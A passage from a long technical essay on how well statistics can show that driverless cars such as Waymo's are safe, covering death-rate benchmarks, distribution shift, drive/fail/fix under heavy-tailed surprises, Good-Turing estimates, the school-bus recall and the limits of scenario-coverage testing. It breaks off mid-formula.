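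Jang mainly compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data and so can include operators that publish none. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across the other's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. Such a large difference in the mix of crashes is one more reason not to infer a death rate from ordinary crashes.

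### Deaths

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but they would have expected only about one at the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

Suppose a fleet drove 200 million miles without a death. At RAND's rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 2.18, and the probability of none is e⁻²·¹⁸, or about 11%. The record would therefore support, with about 89% confidence, the claim that the fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate.

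Confidence that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. RAND's rate covers every kind of road in the United States, including freeways, and every kind of vehicle. If sober people in new cars on the fleet's own streets died at half that rate, the same record would give only 66% confidence, compared with 99% if the proper benchmark were twice RAND's figure. More miles would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the estimate of the human death rate.

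The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco, at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian. These crashes still count in a comparison with human drivers, because the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame.

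The first two fatal crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Human drivers in the data of Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's distance would be involved in six on average, and in two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would raise the figure to 15%. The benchmark is also rough, because it weights each city by how much people drive there, and Waymo's miles are spread differently across the cities.

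### When the conditions change

These figures describe past driving on particular streets. If the car stays the same and only its surroundings change, there is a limit to how far its failure rate can move. Let x stand for the conditions of a mile, such as the road, the weather and the traffic. Let p(x) be the share of miles with those conditions in the old service, q(x) the share in the new one, and f(x) the probability that the car fails in such a mile. The failure probability per mile then changes by

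Σ f(x) · (q(x) − p(x))

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the failure probability rises most if the car always fails in the conditions that have become more common and never fails in the others. The increase then equals the total share of miles that has moved from one set of conditions to another. This share is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the failure probability can rise or fall by at most that amount.

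The limit is reassuring only when the distance is tiny compared with the failure rate. Suppose a car fails once in 100 million miles, a rate of 10⁻⁸. Conditions then change on one mile in ten million, and the car always fails on those miles. The distance is 10⁻⁷, and the new failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. That is eleven times the old rate, although 99.99999% of the driving is unchanged.

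An operator could try to rule out such a shift by driving in the new city and recording what the cars meet. The cars would have to drive about 30 million miles, roughly what Waymo has driven in Austin and Atlanta together, to have a 95% chance of meeting the new conditions even once. Showing directly that the failure rate is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile would take about 27 million failure-free miles, so looking for the shift saves no driving. It can be safer, because the survey cars can have human drivers. But conditions such as floods come in clusters, and 30 million miles in a dry year may include none.

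Somebody also has to recognise the new conditions as new. There are so many rare kinds of situation that each log records only some of them, so a log from the new city will contain many that the old log lacks, even if the underlying mix is identical. The operator can't tell from the logs alone which differences reflect a real change in conditions, or which situations the car would mishandle.

The bound is based on the car's worst possible behavior. If the car fails in only one in a thousand of the new miles, the same shift raises the failure rate by 1%. If no kind of mile becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double, however large the overall shift is. A record therefore carries over fairly well to a city with the same kinds of street in somewhat different proportions. It gives no evidence about conditions that were absent before, so the operator needs other evidence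 that the car can handle them.

### New cities, seasons and software

Results so far suggest that Waymo's performance transfers between cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 65% below the benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco, and the difference comes mostly from San Francisco's higher benchmark. Early results in a new city can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate in Austin to be 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. They caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies.

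Five urban areas are a small sample, and Waymo chose them. Waymo acknowledges that none has much snow, so its comparison does not cover snowy roads. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a separate result. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's new vehicle, the Ojai, is better equipped for snow, but the company is introducing it first in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix.

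New software changes f(x) itself, so the bound on changed conditions no longer applies, even if conditions in the city stay the same. A similar bound holds if the new version behaves differently in only a small share of miles, but the operator would have to know that share to within about one in 100 million for the bound to be useful for deaths.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, reasoning that splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure measures the fleet's effect on road safety so far, and it mostly reflects recent versions because most of the miles are recent. Some evidence suggests that updates have not made the record worse. Teoh and colleagues compare the 68% reduction they found with reductions of 64% and 55% in studies from 2017 and 2024, though the methods differed.

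The fleet now drives about 15 million miles a month, enough to check new software versions against some outcomes after release. If all the cars ran the same version and caused no serious injuries, a month of driving could show that the version was no worse than human drivers on that outcome. The same test for deaths would take nine months, using a benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Few operators would go that long without updating their software, and passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk during the test.

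### Expanding in stages

Operators expand before they have proof of how their cars affect road deaths. They typically start with safety drivers, remove them in a limited area, and then add streets and cities, using each safe stage to justify the next. This bootstrapping argument is attractive because a small fleet can do only limited harm, even if its software is worse than anyone thought, and its miles provide evidence before the fleet grows. Waiting can also do harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back until they were much better.

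A clean record from one stage of deployment gives only limited assurance about the next. By the zero-failure bound, n miles without a failure allow a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so a next stage of n miles could have about three expected failures. To keep that number below 0.3, the operator could add only a tenth of the distance already driven. Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles by the end of January 2025, and it drove nearly four times that distance in the following 17 months. Its injury record was strong enough to support growth at that pace, because injury crashes are common enough to measure. Its record on deaths could not support that pace, so the case for growth had to rest on something else for that risk.

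Waymo's own argument relies on its process for approving each release. It says that every good result in service adds to the confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This avoids assuming that the car stays the same, but the relevant trials are then releases and cities, which are far fewer than miles. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen five successes in five cities should expect a sixth with probability 6/7, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. Detailed knowledge of the process could justify more confidence than the record alone does.

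Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, change of equipment and extension of the operating area can make past data a less reliable guide to future safety. A fleet that has been safer than human drivers so far could lose that advantage with one bad update. He also accuses the industry of declaring victory before it has statistical confidence about deaths. His argument means that an operator can't use the record from one stage of deployment to support the next without explaining why each change left the earlier evidence valid, though it doesn't show that expansion is unsafe.

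A robotaxi programme can fail abruptly, as happened at Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise ended driverless operation that October. Koopman calls this a cautionary tale and worries that Alphabet could push Waymo to expand too fast.

Waymo's expansion has brought recalls and investigations. Koopman includes robotaxis driving into flood water in a list of defects that recalls have addressed. Flooding hardly affects an average until a storm arrives. He also mentions robotaxis blocking intersections during a power cut, which would affect many cars with identical software at once. Most such incidents can occur without injuring anyone, so they may not change the injury rate even when they delay a fire engine.

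Teoh and colleagues report that in 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One such crash barely changes a rate based on hundreds of millions of miles, but Koopman would still want to know whether it belongs to a pattern, such as a failure to drive more cautiously near schools. Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring about pedestrians in general, with seven injury crashes where 93 were expected, but they do not report children or school zones separately.

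Public monitoring lags behind the expansion of these fleets. The IIHS study was published in July 2026, but its data end in December 2024, and Waymo's fleet drove about 220 million more miles between then and the middle of 2026. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says current federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, listing driverless and supervised miles separately.

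## Finding and fixing failures when there are very many rare kinds

Developers of autonomous cars usually drive a car until something goes wrong, work out the cause, change the code or the training data, and send the car out again. Koopman calls this cycle drive/fail/fix in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He argues that the cycle alone may not be enough to make a car acceptably safe, because the real world may contain a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises, which are kinds of situation the developers did not anticipate and the car may mishandle.

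### Two worlds with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, illustrates the argument with two imaginary worlds in which a car at first meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Someone who measured only the overall failure rate could not tell them apart.

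They respond very differently to repair. Suppose surprises of kind i arrive at random at a rate of rᵢ per mile, and the developers fix each kind permanently the first time they see it. The probability that a kind has not yet appeared after T miles is exp(−rᵢT). On average, then, kind i still contributes rᵢ · exp(−rᵢT) to the failure rate, and the expected remaining rate is the sum over all kinds:

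R(T) = Σ rᵢ · exp(−rᵢT)

After 100 million miles, rᵢT is 1 in the 100-kind world, so 37% of the original rate remains. In the 100,000-kind world, rᵢT is only 0.001, so 99.9% remains. Koopman extends the example to a billion miles. By then, the car in the 100-kind world has encountered every kind about ten times, and with luck the developers have fixed them all. In the 100,000-kind world, the car has encountered 1% of the kinds, and the average distance between surprises has grown from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

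Developers in the 100,000-kind world would fix about 100 problems in the first 100 million miles, compared with 63 in the 100-kind world, but these fixes would barely make the car safer. Halving the failure rate would take 69 billion miles, or about 385 years for a fleet that drives 15 million miles a month, as Waymo's does.

Some kinds of real surprises are more frequent than others, and the result depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. The table below applies the same formula to Koopman's worlds and to two others that also start at one surprise per million miles. In one, each kind is half as frequent as the one before it. In the other, frequency falls with the square of the rank, so the second kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, and the third a ninth.

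| Kinds of surprise | Rate left after 100 million miles | Rate left after 1 billion miles | Distance until the rate is one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds, equally frequent | 37% | 0.005% | 460 million miles |
| 100,000 kinds, equally frequent | 99.9% | 99% | 460 billion miles |
| Each kind half as frequent as the one before | 1.4% | 0.14% | 140 million miles |
| Frequency falls with the square of the rank | 6.9% | 2.2% | 4.8 billion miles |

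The last row is a heavy tail in the strict sense, because the rates fall more slowly than an exponential. The first 100 million miles remove 93% of the failure rate, but after that each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times the distance, so the early progress could lead a developer to underestimate how much driving remains.

Nobody has measured which row best describes real streets, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides. The calculation also assumes that every kind needs its own fix. If one change to the training data enabled the car to handle a thousand related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would form 100 families, each arriving once per 100 million miles, and a world with 100,000 kinds would behave exactly like one with 100. Koopman accepted in 2018 that it would help to generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. The dispute over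 drive/fail/fix is therefore largely about how well a fix works in situations that nobody has encountered.

In his recent essay on edge cases, Koopman is pessimistic about this. Good driving depends on local knowledge as well as on recognising objects, and his examples include Halloween, road closures for foot races, and students running across a busy road just before classes start. He thinks companies have realised, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch. But he adds that safety only ever required catching enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, so the important quantity is how much risk remains.

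### Estimating what nobody has seen

A driving log contains information about the remainder, even though by definition none of the unseen kinds are in it. Suppose the developers record every encounter with an unusual situation, including encounters that the car handles well after a fix. The number of times that kind i appears in T miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean rᵢT. The probability that it appears exactly once is rᵢT · exp(−rᵢT), so if f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, its expected value is

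E[f₁] = Σ rᵢT · exp(−rᵢT) = T · R(T)

Dividing by T gives the expected remaining rate R(T). The developers can therefore estimate the total rate of the kinds of surprise they have never seen by dividing the number of kinds they have seen exactly once by the distance driven.

This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds not yet observed. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some of them, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know the probability that the next sequence would be one he had already seen. His colleague Good published the method in 1953. In its usual form, the estimate is the fraction of a random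 sample made up of items that occur only once.

In either of Koopman's worlds, the log of the first 100 million miles would contain about 100 encounters with surprises. In the 100-kind world, about 37 kinds would appear once, 18 twice and 8 at least three times. In the 100,000-kind world, nearly every encounter would be with a kind that appeared only once, and the chance of even one repeat would be about 5%. Dividing the number of kinds that appeared once by the distance gives remaining rates of 0.37 and 1.0 surprises per million miles, which match the formula.

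The comparison fails if the developers log only failures. Once they fix a kind of failure, it does not recur, so each kind appears in the log only once. After a billion miles in the 100-kind world, the log would contain about 100 kinds once each, which suggests a remaining rate of one surprise per 10 million miles. The expected rate is actually one per 22 billion miles.

The dates of the failures supply some of the missing information. In the last 10 million of the first 100 million miles, the developers would find about four new kinds in the 100-kind world and ten in the 100,000-kind world. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman recommends tracking how often new kinds appear. He would count only gaps in the requirements or in the description of the ODD, and leave out ordinary software bugs, where the developers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly. The measure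 is therefore narrower than a count of the times a safety driver takes over. It depends on people looking for surprises, so Koopman wants developers to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. A rising rate may mean that the software has become worse or that the world has changed.

### How precise the estimate is

The Good-Turing estimate has very little bias. McAllester and Schapire prove that, over many samples of size m, its average differs from the average missing mass by at most 1/m. A single sample can be much further off. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true missing mass M₀ is no larger than the estimate G₀ plus a margin:

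M₀ ≤ G₀ + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ) / m)

At 95% confidence, the margin is about 9.2/√m, where m is the number of independent samples. If each of Waymo's 271 million miles counts as one sample, the margin is 0.00056, or one unseen situation every 1,800 miles. That is 56,000 times too wide for a target of 10⁻⁸ per mile, roughly the human death rate. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁸ would take about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ miles, whereas the zero-failure bound for the same target requires 300 million miles.

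A better estimator can narrow the gap only a little. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good-Turing estimate at about 0.61/n for a sample of size n. It also proves that no estimator can guarantee a squared error below about 0.25/n for every distribution. Even an estimator that reached this limit would need 2.5 × 10¹⁵ miles to achieve a typical error of 10⁻⁸.

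Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, looked for better estimators than Good-Turing on smaller problems. They first built one that also uses the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on. Its bias was smaller than Good-Turing's by thousands of orders of magnitude, but its overall error was about the same, because nearly all the error comes from chance variation between samples. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for an estimator suited to each sample. The estimators it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error, roughly the same improvement as collecting a quarter more data. In their tests with 200 kinds, the search helped least in the case most like an open-world log, where a few kinds were common, many were rare and the sample was small. In that case the new estimators were 3% worse on average, though the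 typical one was still better.

These guarantees have to hold for every possible distribution, including those in which a large share of the situations is unseen. For a log in which almost every mile is familiar, the typical error is much smaller. With f₂ as the number of kinds seen exactly twice, it is about

√(f₁ + 2f₂) / T

After 100 million miles, this gives an estimate of 0.37 surprises per million miles for the 100-kind world, with a standard error of 0.09, and 1.0 for the 100,000-kind world, with a standard error of 0.1. The two worlds are therefore easy to tell apart from the log, but both estimates are far too imprecise to verify a rate of 10⁻⁸.

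Counting one-offs gives better evidence of danger than of safety, because the estimate is less precise when there are few of them. A hundred one-offs determine the remaining failure rate to within about 10%, but with only four the standard error is at least half the estimate. If the log contains none, the estimate is zero, which is not credible. Developers then have only the zero-failure bound, so the method does not reduce the driving needed for a target this low.

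### What counts as one kind

Good-Turing works without a list of all possible situations, but it still requires a rule for deciding when two situations are the same. The estimate of the missing mass will be nearly 100% if each combination of street, weather and clothing counts as a separate kind, because almost every scene is then a one-off, and zero if the same log is sorted into junctions, straight roads and car parks, because there are then no one-offs. A tester who files the road worker's hand-held sign under "stop sign" will not notice anything new when it appears. Lists of scenarios have a similar weakness.

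For drive/fail/fix, the most useful rule would group situations that the same fix covers, because making that fix lowers R(T) by their combined rate. But developers usually learn whether two situations share a fix only by trying it on both. Before then they have to guess, and grouping too broadly makes the remainder look smaller than it is.

The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. A power cut that stops a hundred robotaxis at dark traffic lights adds a hundred entries of the same kind in one evening. If the developers count them separately, the kind no longer looks like a one-off, even though there was only one power cut. Counting each power cut once corrects this, but no similar correction can account for kinds that do not exist yet.

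The calculation does not account for severity. A pedestrian with a disco ball and a child stepping out from behind a bus each add one to the count. To convert missing mass to a death rate, an assessor needs to know what share of unseen situations the car would mishandle and what share of those failures would be fatal. If the missing mass were one per million miles, the car mishandled one in ten unseen situations, and one in a hundred of those failures were fatal, unseen situations would cause one death per billion miles. The assessor can estimate those shares only from situations already in the log, and rarer situations may be deadlier.

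The assessor also cannot divide the total among particular hazards. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the many existing results on missing mass apply only to the total probability of everything unseen. If a developer is worried about flooded underpasses but has never encountered one, the Good-Turing estimate adds nothing to the zero-failure bound.

### Waiting for every kind to appear

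The missing mass can be tiny while many kinds remain unseen, so a low estimate does not establish the coverage claim. Hauer and colleagues proposed a stopping rule aimed at that claim, for testers who collect types of scenario from recorded driving. They treat the task as a coupon-collector problem, in which someone buys packets with a random coupon in each until they own the full set. If there are N equally common coupons, the average number of packets is

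N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 100 coupons, this is about 519 packets. The collector fills the first half of the album quickly and spends most of the time on the last few coupons. A 95% chance of completing the set requires about 760 packets.

In the 100-kind world, where a surprise arrives every million miles, the cars would drive an average of 519 million miles before meeting every kind. In the 100,000-kind world, they would drive 1.2 trillion. When some kinds are rarer than others, the rarest ones largely determine the distance. Adding one kind that arrives once per trillion miles to the 100-kind world would increase the average distance by about a trillion miles, but would raise the failure rate by only one part in a million.

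The rule works if the testers know how many kinds of failure there are, or at least how rare the rarest one can be, but in an open world they know neither. In the world with 100,000 kinds, testers who believed there were only 100 would have seen about 100 kinds after 100 million miles, and would stop with 99.9% of the failure rate still in place. A Good-Turing estimate would have shown that most of the failure rate remained, because nearly every kind in their log would have appeared only once.

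### Diminishing returns in software

Software engineers studied drive/fail/fix, which they called reliability growth, long before there were driverless cars. Their models estimate how reliable a program has become from the times between successive failures, with a repair after each one. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such models often predict well if the test inputs resemble those in real use, but only for fairly modest levels of reliability.

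In tests of a command and control system, the program had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure, and a model estimated an average of 289 units until the next one. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Total test time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure had grown less than 4-fold. The ratio of test time to that estimate rose from about 22 to about 70.

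Littlewood and Strigini explain this by the order in which faults appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. As evidence, Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Adams collected on several large systems. About a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. With 10,000 copies in use, each of those faults would still cause about two errors a year among all the copies, so a large user base finds rare faults that no test laboratory would. But removing one of them would spare any single user only about one error in 5,000 years.

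The formula for R(T) gives a limit on how bad the remainder can be if every fix works. A kind's contribution, r · exp(−rT), is greatest when r = 1/T, because more frequent kinds have probably appeared already and less frequent ones matter less. The maximum is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N kinds, then, the expected remaining rate is at most

N / (eT)

With 100 kinds of failure, 3.7 billion miles would bring the expected rate down to 10⁻⁸ per mile, whatever the individual frequencies. With 100,000 kinds, it would take 3.7 trillion miles. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, but using it requires an upper limit on the number of kinds.

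Even a small number of faults can be too many to find and fix when the target failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these values, which implied that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. They extended the line to their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and estimated that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the estimated number of bugs to remove ranged from 9 to 58, and the time to find the last one ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

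Butler and Finelli make two assumptions in this calculation that favor the reliability growth model. They assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, even though the last three repairs in the first program each reduced the failure probability by a factor of less than two. They also assume that failure rates fall exponentially from one bug to the next, which is not a heavy tail. The wait is long because the last bug to be removed has to cause failures at a rate nearly as low as the target. A heavy tail makes the wait longer by adding many more bugs that rare.

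### Fixes that fail

All these calculations assume that a repair works. If each attempt succeeds only with probability s, the developers fix kind i at a rate of srᵢ instead of rᵢ, and the remaining rate becomes

R(T) = Σ rᵢ · exp(−s·rᵢT)

When half the repairs fail, reaching the same failure rate takes twice the distance. In the 100-kind world, 61% of the original rate would remain after 100 million miles instead of 37%. Littlewood and Strigini note that ineffective repairs are easy to include in a model, but that repairs which introduce new faults are much harder. A bad repair can make the system worse by any amount, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

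Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of repairs that did not hold. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (MPR News, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 violations with cameras on its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

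Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). In the recall, Waymo acknowledged at least 12 incidents (Wired, *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*, 2026). In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted five incidents that month after Waymo had updated its software (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). More followed the December recall. The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, but Wired reports that this did not work either.

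A year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. It has not reached a finding, and Bot Mutiny notes that the agency did not give the total number of incidents. Outsiders would need that total, and the number of buses the cars met before and after the update, to work out whether the rate fell. Because the fleet was growing throughout, the update could have partly worked even though most of the incidents came after it, but it did not fix the problem completely.

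Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Waymo also says that none of the Austin incidents led to a collision, and that it is confident its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do.

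Failures that look the same may need different repairs. According to preliminary federal findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car in the Atlanta video also passed a school bus, but preventing an assistant's wrong answer may take a different remedy from correcting software that misreads a stop arm. Recording both incidents only as "passed a school bus" would hide the fact that there are at least two causes.

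Koopman cites the Wired report as evidence that retraining may not fix an edge case. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which developers train one network to turn sensor data into driving decisions instead of building separate modules. If such a system learns an unwanted behavior, it can be hard to find the training data that will remove it. He presents this explanation as speculation, and no public account of the school-bus failures confirms it.

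School buses are common enough for Waymo to check its repairs. If a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that an update had reduced the rate. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks, as long as it reliably detects its own violations. For a situation that occurs once per 100 million miles, the fleet would need more than six months to meet it even once, and many encounters to show that a repair was reliable. To check such a repair before someone's safety depends on it, developers have to recreate the situation on a test track or in simulation. Researchers also use these methods to try to overcome the curse of rarity, the shortage of dangerous events in ordinary driving data.

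## Why covering a list of scenarios does not measure risk

In scenario-based testing, engineers write down the situations a car should handle, recreate them in a simulator or on a test track, and count how many they have tried. According to Zhao and colleagues, the industry favours this method as a complement to mileage.

### From a sentence to a test case

Testers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. A functional scenario is an ordinary sentence, such as "the car meets a road worker holding a stop sign". An abstract scenario puts that sentence into a form a computer can process, often using an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the things in a scene and the relations between them. A logical scenario gives ranges for the scenario's parameters, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a fixed value. If the ontology has no relation for holding, none of the logical or concrete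 scenarios derived from it will include a worker holding a sign.

The scenarios in a test catalogue come from several kinds of source. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes testers who sort the junctions on a map by shape, extract patterns from accident reports or dashcam recordings, or combine the concepts in an ontology. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses four types of accident from Austrian motorways, including lane changes and collisions with a stationary vehicle. *SoVAR* (2024) rebuilds whole scenarios from written accident reports. A catalogue built from accidents is realistic, but it records the mistakes of human drivers. Few people mistake a sign held by a worker for a fixed one, so accident reports are a poor place to look for that error. An ontology can produce scenes that nobody has recorded, but only from the concepts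 it includes.

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) propose that, for a measure of coverage to be useful, a car should score about the same on any two sets of tests with the same coverage. Otherwise a team could get a better result at the same coverage by choosing different tests.

### Too many combinations

Even a modest logical scenario has more concrete versions than anyone can run. With 20 parameters and five values for each, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations, which would take 3 million years to test at one second each. But each scenario took 76 to 92 seconds when Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At that speed, the full set would take more than 200 million years.

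Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values for any few parameters, rather than for all 20. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, which makes 4,750 in total. Each test sets all 20 parameters and so covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs, which means at least 25 tests are needed. An orthogonal array, a textbook design, covers all 4,750 in 125 tests, and smaller designs exist. Triples have 142,500 combinations, and an orthogonal array covers them all in 625 tests, which take about ten minutes at one second each.

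The saving depends on how many values must combine to cause a failure. If two particular values are enough to make the car fail, whatever the other 18 are, a test set that covers every pair will expose the fault. But the car may have several clues to a hand-held sign, and may misread it only when all of them are missing. Suppose it fails only when five conditions coincide: a worker holds the sign, wears no high-visibility jacket, stands round the corner from the roadworks, has the low sun behind them, and is at a junction missing from the car's map. Any five parameters have 3,125 combinations of values, so 625 tests can include at most a fifth of them. For six parameters, the share is at most 4%. Testers can cover larger groups by running more tests, but they can't tell from the design of the array how large the groups need to be.

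A test set also covers each combination only a few times, so testers have to assume that a car which passes once would pass again in similar circumstances. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* examined a related assumption, that an autopilot which completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. All eight autopilots tested violated this assumption when accelerating, and seven did when braking. At a junction with yield signs, for example, the Carla simulator's autopilot accelerated too gently when started partway through a manoeuvre and collided with an approaching vehicle.

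### What a full score leaves out

A team that tests every scenario on its list can still miss a whole class of situations, often because of how it set up the problem. Most simulated tests put one automated car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple rule. Cavaleri and colleagues show an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but when a second automated car replaces that vehicle, with the same starting point and destination, the two collide because each reacts to the other. Testers could run every scenario in a catalogue of scripted traffic without finding that collision. Such collisions matter more as fleets grow and robotaxis meet each other more often.

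Speeds and distances also vary continuously, so testers have to divide them into intervals, and the boundaries are arbitrary. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives a formula for a car that joins a main road while another vehicle approaches. If both travel at the same constant speed, and the danger zone extends five metres either side of the merging point, they can collide only if their distances from that point differ by at most ten metres.

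Suppose a car never slows down for anyone. A tester divides the car's starting distance, from 20 to 140 metres, into three 40-metre intervals, and the other vehicle's, from 0 to 160 metres, into four. Pairing the midpoints of the car's intervals with those of the other vehicle's gives twelve tests, with the car at 40, 80 or 120 metres and the other vehicle at 20, 60, 100 or 140. The two distances always differ by at least 20 metres, so the car passes all twelve tests. These tests cover 100% of the intervals and 100% of the pairs of intervals. If the distances were chosen at random from the same ranges, the car would be on course for a collision in one case out of eight.

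Coverage also has no place for probabilities. Zhao and colleagues define the quantity that an assessor would need, the probability of failure per scenario, as

θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The integral runs over all the concrete scenarios in the ODD and adds up the share of real operation in which the car fails. A coverage score uses neither I(x) nor Op(x). A car could crash in every test without lowering its coverage, and a tester ticks off a situation that arises every minute in the same way as one that arises every decade.

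Passing all the tests gives some information about I(x) but little about θ. A catalogue might divide driving into 1,000 kinds of scenario, and a system might pass 1,000 tests of each kind without a failure. Suppose one kind, following another vehicle, makes up 10% of real operation. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 passes allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3% when following, which would mean 0.03% overall, or one failure in every 3,300 scenarios. A million passes in scenarios sampled at random from real use would have put the limit at about one in 330,000. The catalogue therefore supports a claim about 100 times weaker from the same number of tests, and only if the tests of each kind resemble real use. An assessor who didn't know how often each kind occurs could claim only the 0.3% limit.

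Finding out how often each kind of scenario occurs is itself difficult. Zhao and colleagues point out that the operational profile changes over time, for instance with new roads and roadworks.

### Scenarios compared with miles

Testers also use scenarios to find faults and remove them, and for that purpose an unrepresentative set of tests may be an advantage. Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software engineering to compare the two approaches. They consider a car with a single fault, which makes it fail in a share q of real scenarios. If the tests reveal the fault, the developers repair it completely and introduce no new one, which is generous given Waymo's experience with school buses. After t scenarios chosen at random from real use, as in ordinary driving, the expected failure rate is

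q · (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, they divide the ODD into n kinds and run tᵢ tests of kind i, each of which reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. The expected failure rate is then

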